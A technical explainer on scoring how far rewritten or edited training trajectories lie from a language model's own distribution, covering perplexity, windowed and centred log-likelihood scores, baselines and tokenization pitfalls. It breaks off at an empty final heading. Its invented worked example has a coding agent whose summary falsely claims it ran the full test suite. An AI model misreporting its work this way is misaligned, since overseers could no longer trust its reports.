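# Measuring how far a rewritten trajectory lies from a policy's own distribution

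## What a rewritten trajectory is, and what counts as the policy's own distribution

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything before it, and a sampler draws one. Researchers call this distribution over next tokens the policy, written π. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, answers and tool calls, and the replies from the user and the software environment. A rollout is a trajectory sampled from the policy and left unedited.

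Developers also train models on trajectories, often by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to make target tokens more probable. *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, distinguishes training on the model's own rollouts (on-policy) from training on outputs from an outside source (off-policy). It compares off-policy training to a novice watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions the novice will rarely reach. An edited trajectory falls between the two, because most of it is the model's own text but some of it may be text the model would almost never have written.

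That distance matters because training on such text might cause two harms. The first is capability loss, meaning that the trained model scores lower on tasks it could do before. The second is inconsistent behaviour, meaning that the model acts differently across contexts whose differences should not matter, or describes its actions in a way that does not match what it did.

Developers accept the risk because many rollouts are nearly right, and throwing them away wastes the good part. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, had a model compare its own failed solutions to hard mathematics problems with reference solutions, find the first wrong step in each and write a replacement for that step alone. For agents, which act through tools over many steps, *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (2025) describes a stronger model that flags and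 corrects wrong actions. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, shortened rollouts by cutting reasoning that continues after the correct answer has appeared. Other edits change the model's conduct. In one experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, a model rewrote ordinary advice to express concern for animals throughout.

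Whatever produces the new text, whether a person, another model or the policy itself under a different prompt, is the editor distribution, written μ.

### The probability of a trajectory, and its three parts

Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the tokens the policy writes in a trajectory τ, and let $h_t$ be everything in the record before $y_t$, including user messages and tool output. Then

$$\pi(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(y_t \mid h_t), \qquad \log \pi(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid h_t).$$

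User and tool text enters through $h_t$ but contributes no factors of its own. The policy did not write this text, so a strange compiler error is not evidence that the policy's tokens are atypical. Strictly, π(τ) is the probability of the policy's tokens given the user and tool text, not the probability of the whole trajectory.

The tokens a developer scores can differ from the tokens it trains on. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's interface and gives each of the model's messages a weight of 0 or 1, which determines whether the model trains on that message. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) describes a variant of reinforcement learning that keeps a prefix as context but leaves it out of the loss. An improbable passage left out of the loss does not directly train the model, but it is still part of the context for later tokens.

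An edited trajectory divides into a kept prefix $a$, an edited span $e$ and a continuation $c$, and the log-probability divides with it:

$$\log \pi(\tau') = \log \pi(a) + \log \pi(e \mid a) + \log \pi(c \mid a, e).$$

The prefix comes from a real rollout, and its probability is unchanged. Low-probability tokens are expected in the edited span, and Wei and colleagues give an example. They keep the reasoning up to a point where they have checked that the answer is available, insert a closing answer, and let the model regenerate its final response. In the representative case they plot, the policy often gives low probability to the tokens just after the cut.

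The continuation is easier to get wrong, because an editor can handle it in two ways. The editor can keep the original text, but the policy wrote that text after the old sentence and assigns it different probabilities after the new one. For example, if the policy wrote that a test passed and the edit changes this to a failure, a next paragraph that still treats the test as passed becomes very unlikely. Alternatively, the editor can have the policy write a new continuation from the edited point. That text is on-policy given its context, although the policy might seldom have reached that context unaided. *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?* (2026) includes both treatments, deleting an error from a reasoning trace and then either keeping the rest or having the model regenerate everything after that point.

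A similar problem arises inside a single agent step, where a corrected action may no longer fit the reasoning that led to the faulty one. *CLEANER* (2026) measures how similar the failed code and the corrected code are. If the similarity is above a threshold, the method keeps the old reasoning and replaces only the code. Otherwise, it discards the old reasoning as well. *STeCa* (2025) has a model generate the thought that would have led to the correct action.

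If a rewrite changes a command, the recorded tool output still responds to the original command. The repair editor in *EvoIn* (2026) may change only the agent's steps, not system or user text, and the procedure then replays the trajectory to remove stale observations. *SynthAgent* (2025) refines web-use trajectories without returning to the environment, which limits the edits it can safely make. It deletes redundant steps, such as repeated scrolling, and swaps two steps only when neither affects the other.

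Yang and colleagues also tested which parts to train on. After SFT on the prefix plus the replacement step, their model solved 202 of 235 problems at least once. Leaving out the prefix reduced that to 162. Adding the resampled continuation reduced it to 111, which they attribute to a narrower range of solutions left for later reinforcement learning to explore. That drop is hard to explain by distance from the policy alone, because the policy wrote the continuation freely from the corrected step.

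### Fixing the reference

The policy's own distribution is defined only for a specific checkpoint, prompt and sampling rule. The same text can be likely under one combination of these and unlikely under another.

The checkpoint matters because training changes the policy, so text that is on-policy for one checkpoint may not be for a later one. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrite training data to bring it closer to the model, and they note that even with perfect rewriting, a gap would open as updates proceed. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares a fixed dataset with data resampled continually from the current policy. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter model, training on the fixed set shortened answers only modestly and reduced accuracy considerably, while training on fresh data shortened them quickly and preserved accuracy.

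The policy's distribution also depends on the prompt. A common recipe shows the model a question $x$, a reference answer $y^\star$ and an instruction to rewrite the answer in its own words, so the rewrite is a sample from $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y^\star, \text{instruction})$. But the fine-tuned model will later see only the question, so the distribution of interest is $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$. In *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out that a rewrite can be typical of the first distribution but not the second, so they score each rewrite with only the question as context. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of a conversation, also changes the distribution.

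Then there is the sampling rule. Temperature $T$ reshapes the distribution before a token is drawn:

$$\pi_T(v \mid h) \propto \pi(v \mid h)^{1/T}.$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution towards likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$. Suppose four tokens are possible at some position, with probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. At temperature 0.7 these become roughly 0.70, 0.26, 0.04 and 0.005, and a top-p of 0.95 then keeps only the first two. The raw policy would write the third token about one time in twelve, but any text with that token at this position now has a log-probability of minus infinity under the truncated distribution.

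Sampling settings vary between papers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 throughout, whereas Yang and colleagues used 1.0 for both when they evaluated their fine-tuned model, to match the settings in their reinforcement learning. *REVO* (2026) reports that one form of on-policy distillation, which learns from the sampled token alone, got substantially worse once sampling moved away from temperature 1 and top-p 1.

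The natural reference for judging what SFT will do to a model is the checkpoint at the start of training, with the context that the training example will carry, at temperature 1 and with no truncation. The standard SFT loss computes those probabilities at its first step. A developer who wants to know whether an edited text would stand out among deployed outputs should use the deployment settings. Either choice is defensible, but the edited text should be scored under the same settings used to sample the rollouts. Rollouts at a low temperature look more probable under the raw policy than rollouts at temperature 1, so if the settings differ, some of the apparent gap would come from the sampler.

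### Off-policy and off-model

Text is off-policy when it comes from any distribution other than the policy as normally sampled, and it can be more or less so. Text is off-model when a different model wrote it. People conflate the terms because they overlap a great deal, but they differ both by definition and in experiments.

Prasanna, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, had models answer under a system prompt telling them to talk like a pirate, then trained each model on its own pirate answers under a normal system prompt. The data was off-policy, since nobody would expect these models to talk like pirates by default, but it was not off-model. Training on it did little or no damage, apart from a drop on an instruction-following test that directly penalises the style. De la Fuente and Conmy chose their terms with a similar result in mind. They had Qwen3.5-4B,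 a small open model, rewrite responses that GPT-4.1 had drafted. Most researchers would call those rewrites off-policy, yet training on them preserved more of the model's ability to answer hard science questions than training on GPT-4.1's own rewrites did.

Which model writes a rewrite doesn't fully determine its effect either. In a follow-up check, rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model related to the student, preserved that ability about as well as the student's own rewrites did. De la Fuente and Conmy take this to mean that closeness to the student's distribution is what matters. If so, "off-model" is a convenient label, but a direct measure of that closeness should be more informative.

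Macar and colleagues define "on-policy" more strictly than most. They count an insertion into a model's reasoning as on-policy only if the model could plausibly have produced it from the text just before it. A sentence that the same model wrote on another run, in another context, counts as off-policy. In their experiments on decision-making, such transplanted sentences had small effects on what the model did next, as did handwritten ones, while sentences resampled in place had larger effects.

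### One text, or a set of texts

Whether a single trajectory is typical of a policy is a different question from how far a collection of trajectories differs from what the policy would produce. Suppose a policy opens half its solutions with "First" and half with "Let", and an editor changes every opening to "First". The policy gives each of these openings probability one half, so no single text reveals the editing. But the policy would open a hundred solutions in a row with "First" with probability $2^{-100}$. Conversely, if you sample any policy often enough, some of its own rollouts will look odd.

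Wang and colleagues score each rewrite by its average negative log-probability per token. They separately reward variety among rewrites of the same question, because fixed rewriting templates can produce texts that are each likely but similar to one another. Average log-probability, and the perplexity computed from it, describes a single text, so comparing sets of texts requires a measure like the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions assign to samples from the first.

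### An example to compute on

We can apply the different measures to one invented example. A coding agent fixes a bug, writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, commands and summary. One sentence of the summary claims that the agent ran the whole test suite, but it ran only one test file. An editor replaces that 20-token sentence with 20 tokens saying that the agent ran one file, and leaves the other 980 tokens unchanged.

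| Quantity (all values invented) | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy tokens in the trajectory | 1,000 |
| Kept tokens | 980, with average log-probability −0.30 nats |
| Edited tokens | 20, with average log-probability −3.0 nats |
| Entropy at every position | 0.30 nats |
| Variance of log-probability, per token | 0.5 |

A nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. An average of −0.30 nats per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.74 per token, and −3.0 to about 0.05. Entropy is the average negative log-probability of the policy's own samples at a position, so the kept tokens are exactly as predictable as genuine samples would be. The variance is how much a token's log-probability varies around its average when the policy samples it.

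The kept tokens contribute 980 × (−0.30) = −294 nats and the edited tokens contribute 20 × (−3.0) = −60, for a total of −354. A genuine rollout of the same length would average −300, and the edited tokens, which are 2% of the text, account for the entire 54-nat difference.

These numbers are simpler than real ones in at least two ways. In real text, entropy varies widely across tokens because some are nearly certain and others are hard to predict. The text kept after the edit also has the same average as before, as though it followed the new sentence as naturally as the old one, but in practice the original continuation may fit the new sentence less well.

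## Log-likelihood and perplexity under the policy

The most direct measure of how far an edited trajectory lies from a policy is the probability that the policy gives it. To compute it, a developer runs the finished text through the model once, without sampling anything. At every position, the developer looks up the log-probability of the token that actually comes next, masking (leaving out of the score) the user and tool text. For the $n$ policy tokens that remain, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of each token and the average over the trajectory are

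$$\ell_t = -\log \pi(y_t \mid h_t), \qquad \mathrm{NLL}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ell_t.$$

Perplexity is the exponential of that average:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\tau) = \exp\big(\mathrm{NLL}(\tau)\big).$$

A perplexity of 4 means that the policy was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

A mask that covers only the tokens the policy sampled would leave out the edited span, so the developer has to add it back. *Polar* (2026), which describes a system for training agents by reinforcement learning, uses this kind of mask to mark which tokens are trainable. Chat templates, which join separate messages into one string, also insert tokens that no model wrote. For example, Qwen3 models stop at an end-of-turn marker and the template then adds a newline, according to *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an LMSYS post about keeping exact tokens during training.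 The score should include the marker but not the newline.

It also matters whether a published figure is a sum or an average. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) scored agents' actions under the base model, with the history held fixed. The mean was 12.20 nats for actions from the agent after reinforcement learning and 10.25 for the base model's own actions. They describe these figures as per-token, but their formula sums over all the tokens in an action. The formula must be right, because 10.25 nats per token would mean a perplexity of about 28,000 on the base model's own text.

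### What averaging hides

In the bug-fixing example, an editor replaced one 20-token sentence in a trajectory of 1,000 policy tokens.

| Score | Typical rollout | Edited trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Total NLL (nats) | 300 | 354 |
| Mean NLL | 0.300 | 0.354 |
| Perplexity | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Mean NLL of the 20-token sentence | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Perplexity of the 20-token sentence | 1.35 | 20 |

The whole text is $e^{54}$, or roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$, times less likely than a typical rollout of its length, yet its perplexity has barely moved. If $m$ of the $n$ tokens are new, the mean rises by

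$$\frac{m}{n}\,\big(\bar\ell_{\text{edited}} - \bar\ell_{\text{kept}}\big) = 0.02 \times 2.7 = 0.054 \text{ nats}.$$

In a trajectory of 10,000 tokens the same edit would raise the mean by 0.0054 nats.

Using the total NLL instead of the mean doesn't solve the problem, because the total also varies between genuine rollouts. If tokens are independent and each has the example's variance of 0.5, the total over $n$ genuine tokens has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5n}$, which is 22 nats at 1,000 tokens and 71 nats at 10,000. The 54-nat gap is therefore 2.4 standard deviations in the shorter trajectory but only 0.8 in the longer one, which is too small to notice. Over the 20 edited tokens alone, the standard deviation is 3.2 nats, so the same gap is 17 standard deviations.

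Real edits can also be a small share of the text. Yang and colleagues, who replaced the first wrong step of mathematics solutions, computed the average NLL of several kinds of training text under the base model. The model's own attempts with one step replaced had the lowest average, followed by solutions the model had rewritten in full, outputs from DeepSeek-R1 (a more capable reasoning model), and reference solutions. They attribute the low NLL of the edited attempts to the base model having written most of each text. The replacement steps were typically under 200 tokens long, whereas full rollouts averaged nearly 7,000. The average therefore describes the training set reasonably well but is a very poor measure of how natural the new steps were. To measure that, they plotted the average probability of the replacement tokens alone. After fine-tuning, this probability rose on both training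 problems and unseen ones.

### Scoring the edit locally

A developer who has kept a record of the edit can score the edited span by itself. This is the simplest remedy and usually the best, but it misses any loss of fit between the new sentence and the original text kept after it. To measure this, score the kept continuation $c$ twice, once after the old sentence and once after the new one:

$$\Delta_c = \log \pi(c \mid a, e_{\text{old}}) - \log \pi(c \mid a, e_{\text{new}}).$$

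Suppose that in the example the average log-probability of the first 30 tokens after the new sentence fell from −0.3 nats to −1.0. That would add 21 nats to the gap without changing the span's own score. The two numbers are worth reporting separately because rewording the edit may reduce the first, while a large $\Delta_c$ is a reason to regenerate the continuation.

Perplexity can rise simply because a new fact is unexpected. *In-Context Editing* (2024), which concerns changing the facts that a model has learned, adjusts for this by dividing the perplexity of the text that follows the fact by the perplexity of the prompt and fact together. However, a more surprising fact increases the denominator, so a low ratio may mean that the following text is natural, or only that the fact is very surprising.

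If the location of the edit is unknown, one option is to slide a window of $w$ tokens along the trajectory and keep the highest average:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{worst}}(\tau) = \max_i \frac{1}{w} \sum_{t=i}^{i+w-1} \ell_t.$$

Hsu, Tseng and colleagues (2026) used this formula in *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* for models that continue recorded speech. Their test recordings contained abrupt changes, such as a new speaker halfway through. Under the stronger models, NLL spiked briefly after the change, and averaging over the whole recording hid the spike. They also tried a fixed half-second window starting at the change. Their proposed measures, some of which were based on generated speech instead of likelihood, reached a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, compared with 0.64 for whole-recording perplexity. The formulas are more likely to apply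 to text than the results are. Hsu and colleagues argue that coherence in text depends on longer context than acoustic consistency does, so the rise in NLL after a textual edit may last longer.

The score also depends on window length. In the example, a 20-token window that lines up with the edit scores 3.0, but a 100-token window around it scores 0.84. Every genuine rollout also has a worst window, and longer rollouts are more likely to contain a bad one, so the rewritten trajectory's worst window should be compared with those of genuine rollouts of similar length.

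Counting improbable tokens avoids the choice of window but requires a threshold. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, flagged every token with a perplexity above 2.5, meaning a probability below 0.4. These made up about 20 to 24% of the tokens in reference answers to coding and mathematics problems. They wanted to exclude those tokens from training. The threshold is far too loose for finding an edit, because the policy often samples tokens below it. At the four-token position from the sampling example (0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02), it does so 40% of the time.

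A stricter threshold, such as 0.001, gives fewer false alarms but can miss an edit whose tokens are all moderately unlikely. For example, twenty tokens at −3.0 nats each would produce no flags, while five tokens at −10.5 and fifteen at −0.5, which have the same average, would produce five flags.

Several faint edits scattered through a long text call for a way to combine weak evidence. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, inserted sentences from real Wikipedia articles into articles by ChatGPT. They scored each sentence by its average NLL, then calculated a P-value, the share of model-written sentences of the same length that scored at least as high. With $N$ sentences and P-values sorted as $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots$, they computed a statistic called Higher Criticism:

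$$\mathrm{HC}_j = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{j/N - p_{(j)}}{\sqrt{(j/N)(1 - j/N)}},$$

and took the largest value over the smallest quarter of the P-values. It is large when more sentences have small P-values than chance would produce. Imagine a text of 50 sentences in which five have a P-value of 0.005. Multiplying the smallest P-value by the number of sentences, the usual (Bonferroni) correction for running many tests, gives 0.25, which is not significant. But $\mathrm{HC}_5$ is 2.24, which Kashtan and Kipnis's simulations would put just beyond the 5% level. In their tests Higher Criticism was more accurate than the smallest P-value at every editing rate they compared. The method didn't work on sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, so an edit that changes a single number or file name would probably escape it.

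Kashtan and Kipnis scored the text with other models, GPT-2 and Phi-2, because ChatGPT's interface did not give them token probabilities. They also argue on theoretical grounds that this needn't be a disadvantage. If the writing model imitates human text more closely than any candidate scorer does, it is the worst choice for telling its own sentences from human ones. The policy is still the right scorer for measuring distance from the policy, but another model may be better at detecting edits.

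### A baseline of rollouts

These scores need a baseline from the same model on the same kind of task. Wu and colleagues found that answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct had an average perplexity under the same model of 1.16 on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and 1.34 on competition mathematics. The reference answers averaged 4.83 and 2.45, respectively. A perplexity of 1.34 is ordinary for this model in mathematics but about two standard deviations above its average on the Python problems. The 1.16 and 1.34 baselines are probably too low, because Wu and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 and kept only answers that agreed with the reference.

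Self-perplexity is the perplexity a policy assigns to text meant to pass as its own, compared with the perplexity of its real rollouts. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, made this kind of comparison for models that learned to solve jigsaw puzzles. They drew 16 rollouts from the base model and plotted the range of their perplexities as a reference. Reasoning by GPT-4o typically had much higher perplexity than reasoning by a version of the base model trained with reinforcement learning. The perplexity of the trained model's reasoning tended towards the lower end of the base model's range.

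A percentile makes the comparison more precise. Sample $M$ rollouts on the same prompt, score them exactly as you score the edited text, and count the number $b$ whose NLL is at least as high. Then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{M+1}.$$

If 3 of 199 rollouts score at least as high as the edited text, $p$ is 0.02 and the text sits at about the 98th percentile. The number of rollouts limits how small $p$ can be. With 16 rollouts, it cannot fall below 1/17, or about 0.06. Kashtan and Kipnis had the same problem with 18 articles that a human editor changed for them. They had only around a hundred reference sentences for most sentence lengths, so no sentence could get a P-value much below 0.01, and nothing in any article was significant after Bonferroni correction.

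Even a small baseline, such as 16 rollouts per prompt, is useful for judging a whole dataset. If a thousand edited trajectories were typical of the policy, their percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A cluster near the top would show a shift away from the policy, which a single trajectory's percentile could not establish.

The natural baseline for an edited span is what the policy would have written in the same place. The developer can sample a few hundred continuations of the kept prefix from the policy, stop each at the end of a sentence, and score them. A useful report would give the NLL of the span and of the whole text, the median and percentile for each, the number of rollouts, and the sampling settings.

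A text can be too probable, so both ends of the percentile scale matter. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, gives a lower NLL than sampling. At the four-token position above, the greedy choice has an NLL of 0.51 nats, while samples average 0.95. Repetition also lowers NLL, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. A text that loops can therefore have very low perplexity and still look nothing like a normal rollout.

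The two kinds of error can also cancel out. If an editing model smoothed the other 980 tokens in the example, raising their log-probability by an average of 0.055 nats each, the total would return to −300 and the whole-text score would no longer show the effect of the new sentence.

Hard prompts have the opposite effect. The policy spreads its probability over more continuations, so each one, including the policy's own, gets a lower probability. Comparing rollouts on the same prompt removes much of this effect, but difficulty also varies within a text. Kashtan and Kipnis found higher perplexity in the first sentence of a paragraph and lower average perplexity in longer sentences. Centred scores account for this variation more directly by subtracting the entropy at each position.

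### Errors in scoring

The same string can correspond to several token sequences, so a correct formula still gives a wrong answer if the model receives the wrong sequence. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), about training agents inside existing software, gives the example of a model that writes "having" as "h" and "aving". When the software converts these tokens to text and encodes the text again, it may get "hav" and "ing", which the policy gives a different probability.

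Decoding and re-encoding an ordinary rollout rarely changes its tokens. Dong and Qin (2026) tested this on rollouts from four models in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* and found changes in up to 5.2% of rollouts but no more than 0.08% of tokens. In edited text, tokens can also change at the joins, where the last characters of the kept text and the first characters of the new text might normally form one token.

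*ProRL Agent* (2026), another training system, avoids this problem by keeping the numerical IDs of the tokens that the model sampled and encoding only new messages. This also works for edits if someone checks the places where new tokens meet the original ones. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains how to get the original IDs from vLLM, a widely used program for running language models.

Chat templates cause larger errors. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete the model's reasoning from before the last user message, as LMSYS describes. Some agent software sends terminal output as user messages, so earlier reasoning disappears each time a command returns. A developer who renders the finished trajectory once and scores it in a single pass may then score an action without the reasoning that led to it. Turning off the deletion is also wrong if the policy acted without its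 earlier reasoning, because it adds context the policy never had. NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* points out the same problem in coding agents that summarise or cut their history as it grows. In such cases each turn needs its own pass, with the context the policy had at that turn.

Reasoning that a provider hides altogether is harder to deal with. The probability of an answer $z$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the reasoning $r$ that could have come before it:

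$$\pi(z \mid x) = \sum_r \pi(r \mid x)\,\pi(z \mid x, r).$$

Scoring the answer directly after the question, with no reasoning in between, gives only the term $\pi(z \mid x, r)$ for an empty $r$. An answer that was nearly certain after a long calculation can have a very low probability without it.

Formatting can also change unintentionally. In one of LMSYS's examples, a model writes a tool call in compact form, and the template later prints it with a space after every comma and colon. LMSYS's checking tool compares decoded text between message markers, so by design it accepts different tokens that spell the same string. That check is too lenient for likelihood scores, where the token IDs of the kept text should match exactly.

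The same model can score the same tokens differently depending on the software that runs it. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that, with identical weights, the software used to train a model and the software used to sample from it gave significantly different token probabilities. For certain tokens, one gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Edited texts and baseline rollouts should therefore be scored with the same software.

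A good test of the whole procedure is to rescore some unedited rollouts and compare the results with the log-probabilities recorded during sampling. *T1* (2026), on training agents that work in a terminal, defines this discrepancy for each token and separates positions that match exactly from those where re-encoding changed the tokens. If the unedited rollouts scored 0.05 nats per token higher than the sampler recorded, scoring error could account for almost all of the 0.054-nat rise in the example.

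## Correcting likelihood for uncertainty: centred scores

A token that the policy gives a probability of 0.01 has an NLL of 4.6 nats, whether it is ordinary or odd in context. If the agent is inventing a name for a test user and a hundred names are equally likely, every name has that probability, so any of them is ordinary. If the agent is closing a bracket and the policy gives the right bracket a probability of 0.99, a token at 0.01 is odd.

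What differs is the entropy, the policy's average NLL at that position:

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi(v \mid h_t)\,\log \pi(v \mid h_t).$$

It is 4.6 nats for the name and about 0.06 for the bracket. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, add the entropy to the log-probability of the token that actually appears:

$$\varphi_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid h_t) + H_t.$$

They call this the centred log-likelihood and build their Distribution Discriminant Theory on it. The name scores 0 and the wrong bracket scores about −4.5. The calculation needs the policy's full next-token distribution, which the model computes anyway when it scores a text. A commercial interface that returns only the few most likely tokens does not provide enough to compute the score exactly.

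### How the score behaves on genuine rollouts

The four-token position from the sampling example has an entropy of 0.95 nats.

| Probability | Log-probability | Centred score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −0.51 | +0.44 |
| 0.30 | −1.20 | −0.26 |
| 0.08 | −2.53 | −1.58 |
| 0.02 | −3.91 | −2.96 |

At every position, a token sampled from the policy has an expected score of zero, because its expected log-probability is $-H_t$ and the score adds $H_t$.

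The running total of the scores along a rollout is $S_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \varphi_t$. Whatever the policy has written so far, the next score averages zero, so the expected total after the next token equals the present total. A random process with this property is called a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. This property doesn't require the tokens to be independent, which matters because each token in a text depends on the earlier ones. On a genuine rollout, the total fluctuates around zero with no trend.

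The reason to centre the score is to remove noise. Raw log-probability varies partly because some contexts are harder to predict than others, and partly because the sampler sometimes picks an unlikely token. For a genuine token in a randomly drawn context, these two sources of variance add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log \pi) = \mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the log-probability within a single context. Adding the entropy eliminates the first term. Zhang and colleagues judge a score $S$ by its signal-to-noise ratio:

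$$\mathrm{SNR}(S) = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{foreign}] - \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{own}]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(S \mid \text{own})}.$$

Entropy is provably the best quantity to add to a token's log-probability, among all quantities that depend only on the policy's distribution at that position.

The proof assumes that foreign and genuine tokens appear in the same contexts, so that the entropy cancels out of the numerator. It also applies to one token at a time, and centring can add noise over a whole text. For example, if a policy writes A, BC or BD, each with probability one third, every output has a log-probability of −1.10, so the raw total doesn't vary. But the centred total is −0.46 for A and +0.23 for BC and BD.

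Real text seems to behave more like the theorem than like this counterexample. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, tested almost the same score as a detector of machine-written text. They divided the centred total by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t \varphi_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \sum_v \pi(v \mid h_t)\,\big(\log \pi(v \mid h_t)\big)^2 - H_t^2.$$

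They scored human passages and passages from five models, with each model scoring its own. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random machine passage scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is chance. Likelihood alone averaged 0.868 and entropy alone 0.505, but $z$ averaged 0.989. Entropy by itself was barely better than chance, yet it removed most of the errors that likelihood made, as you would expect if its role is to cancel noise. Dividing by the standard deviation helped much less. The models were small by current standards, with at most 20 billion parameters, and the machine passages were continuations of human openings, not edited trajectories.

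### The example, and a bound on false alarms

In the bug-fixing example, every position has an entropy of 0.30 nats. The average centred score is −0.30 + 0.30 = 0 for the 980 kept tokens and −3.0 + 0.30 = −2.7 for the 20 edited tokens, so the centred total is −54.

| Scored text | Centred total | Standard deviation | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory, 1,000 tokens | −54 | 22.4 | −2.4 |
| Edited span, 20 tokens | −54 | 3.2 | −17 |

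Raw likelihood gave the same 2.4 and 17 because entropy is constant in the example, so centring has no variation in entropy to remove. Suppose instead that average entropy varied between genuine rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, this variation alone would give the raw total a standard deviation of 50 nats. If it were independent of the variance already in the example, the combined standard deviation would be about 55 nats, and the edit would lie only one standard deviation from the average. The centred score would still put it at 2.4. Centring doesn't fix dilution, though, so the edited span is still worth scoring separately.

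Zhang and colleagues also give a limit on how often a genuine rollout would score this low by chance. They clip each token's score so that it lies between $-B$ and $B$, and then apply Freedman's inequality, a standard result about martingales with bounded steps:

$$P\big(\tilde S_n \le -\gamma\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2\,(V_n + B\gamma/3)}\right).$$

Here $\tilde S_n$ is the total of the clipped scores, $\gamma$ is how far below zero the alarm threshold lies, and $V_n$ is the sum of the per-token variances. With $B = 10$ and $\gamma = 54$, the bound is about 0.12 for the whole trajectory, where $V_n$ is 500, and about 1 in 2,000 for the span, where $V_n$ is 10. A normal approximation would give less than 0.01 for the whole trajectory. The bound is looser because it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. This makes it safer for short spans, where a single token can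 dominate the total. The bound applies to the span only if the developer knows where the edit is before looking at the scores.

### Foreign text can score above zero

The bound concerns false alarms. Whether the score catches foreign text depends on what such text scores on average. In the main text of their paper, Zhang and colleagues give the expected score of a token from an editor μ as minus the KL divergence, which would mean that foreign text always averages below zero. The full calculation is

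$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\varphi] = \sum_v \mu(v)\log \pi(v) + H(\pi) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) + H(\pi) - H(\mu),$$

with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_v \mu(v)\,\log \frac{\mu(v)}{\pi(v)}.$$

In their appendix, they derive this expression and state that the average is negative only if the divergence exceeds the entropy gap, $H(\pi) - H(\mu)$. They argue that it typically does.

That is a reasonable expectation for an editor whose wording is very different from the policy's, but it fails for one that favours the policy's most likely words. If the editor is the policy itself at temperature 0.7, the KL divergence at the earlier four-token position is 0.03 nats, but the entropy falls by 0.19 nats, so the average score is +0.16. Greedy decoding has zero entropy and can never score below zero.

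Zhang and colleagues' own results show the effect. They took questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in eight attempts and had the model answer them under several conditions. In three, it answered normally at different temperatures. In another, called self-distillation, they gave it the question and the reference answer and had it imitate the style of an example response.

| How the model wrote the text | Average centred score | Tokens scoring −5 or lower |
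|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | +0.067 | 0.00% |
| Temperature 0.3 | +0.052 | 0.03% |
| Temperature 0.7 | +0.012 | 0.58% |
| Self-distillation | −0.113 | 2.26% |

The self-distilled text scores below zero, as the theory predicts for foreign text, even though Zhang and colleagues say such text can look right to a human reader. But the normal answers all score above zero, and their averages rise as the temperature falls. Text at temperature 0.1 is further from the policy at temperature 1 than text at 0.7 is, but an arrow in the original table marks higher averages as better, which would make the text at 0.1 the most typical of the policy.

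The −0.113 may also understate how far the self-distilled text is from the policy's distribution. A model that can see the answer probably has fewer plausible ways to continue, so its text would have lower entropy than the policy's. If the entropy gap were 0.1 nats per token, the KL divergence would be 0.213.

A high score is therefore not a good target in itself. This matters for Hinted Decoding, the paper's method of rewriting answers, because it rewards tokens for high scores rather than scores near zero.

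### Two-sided tests

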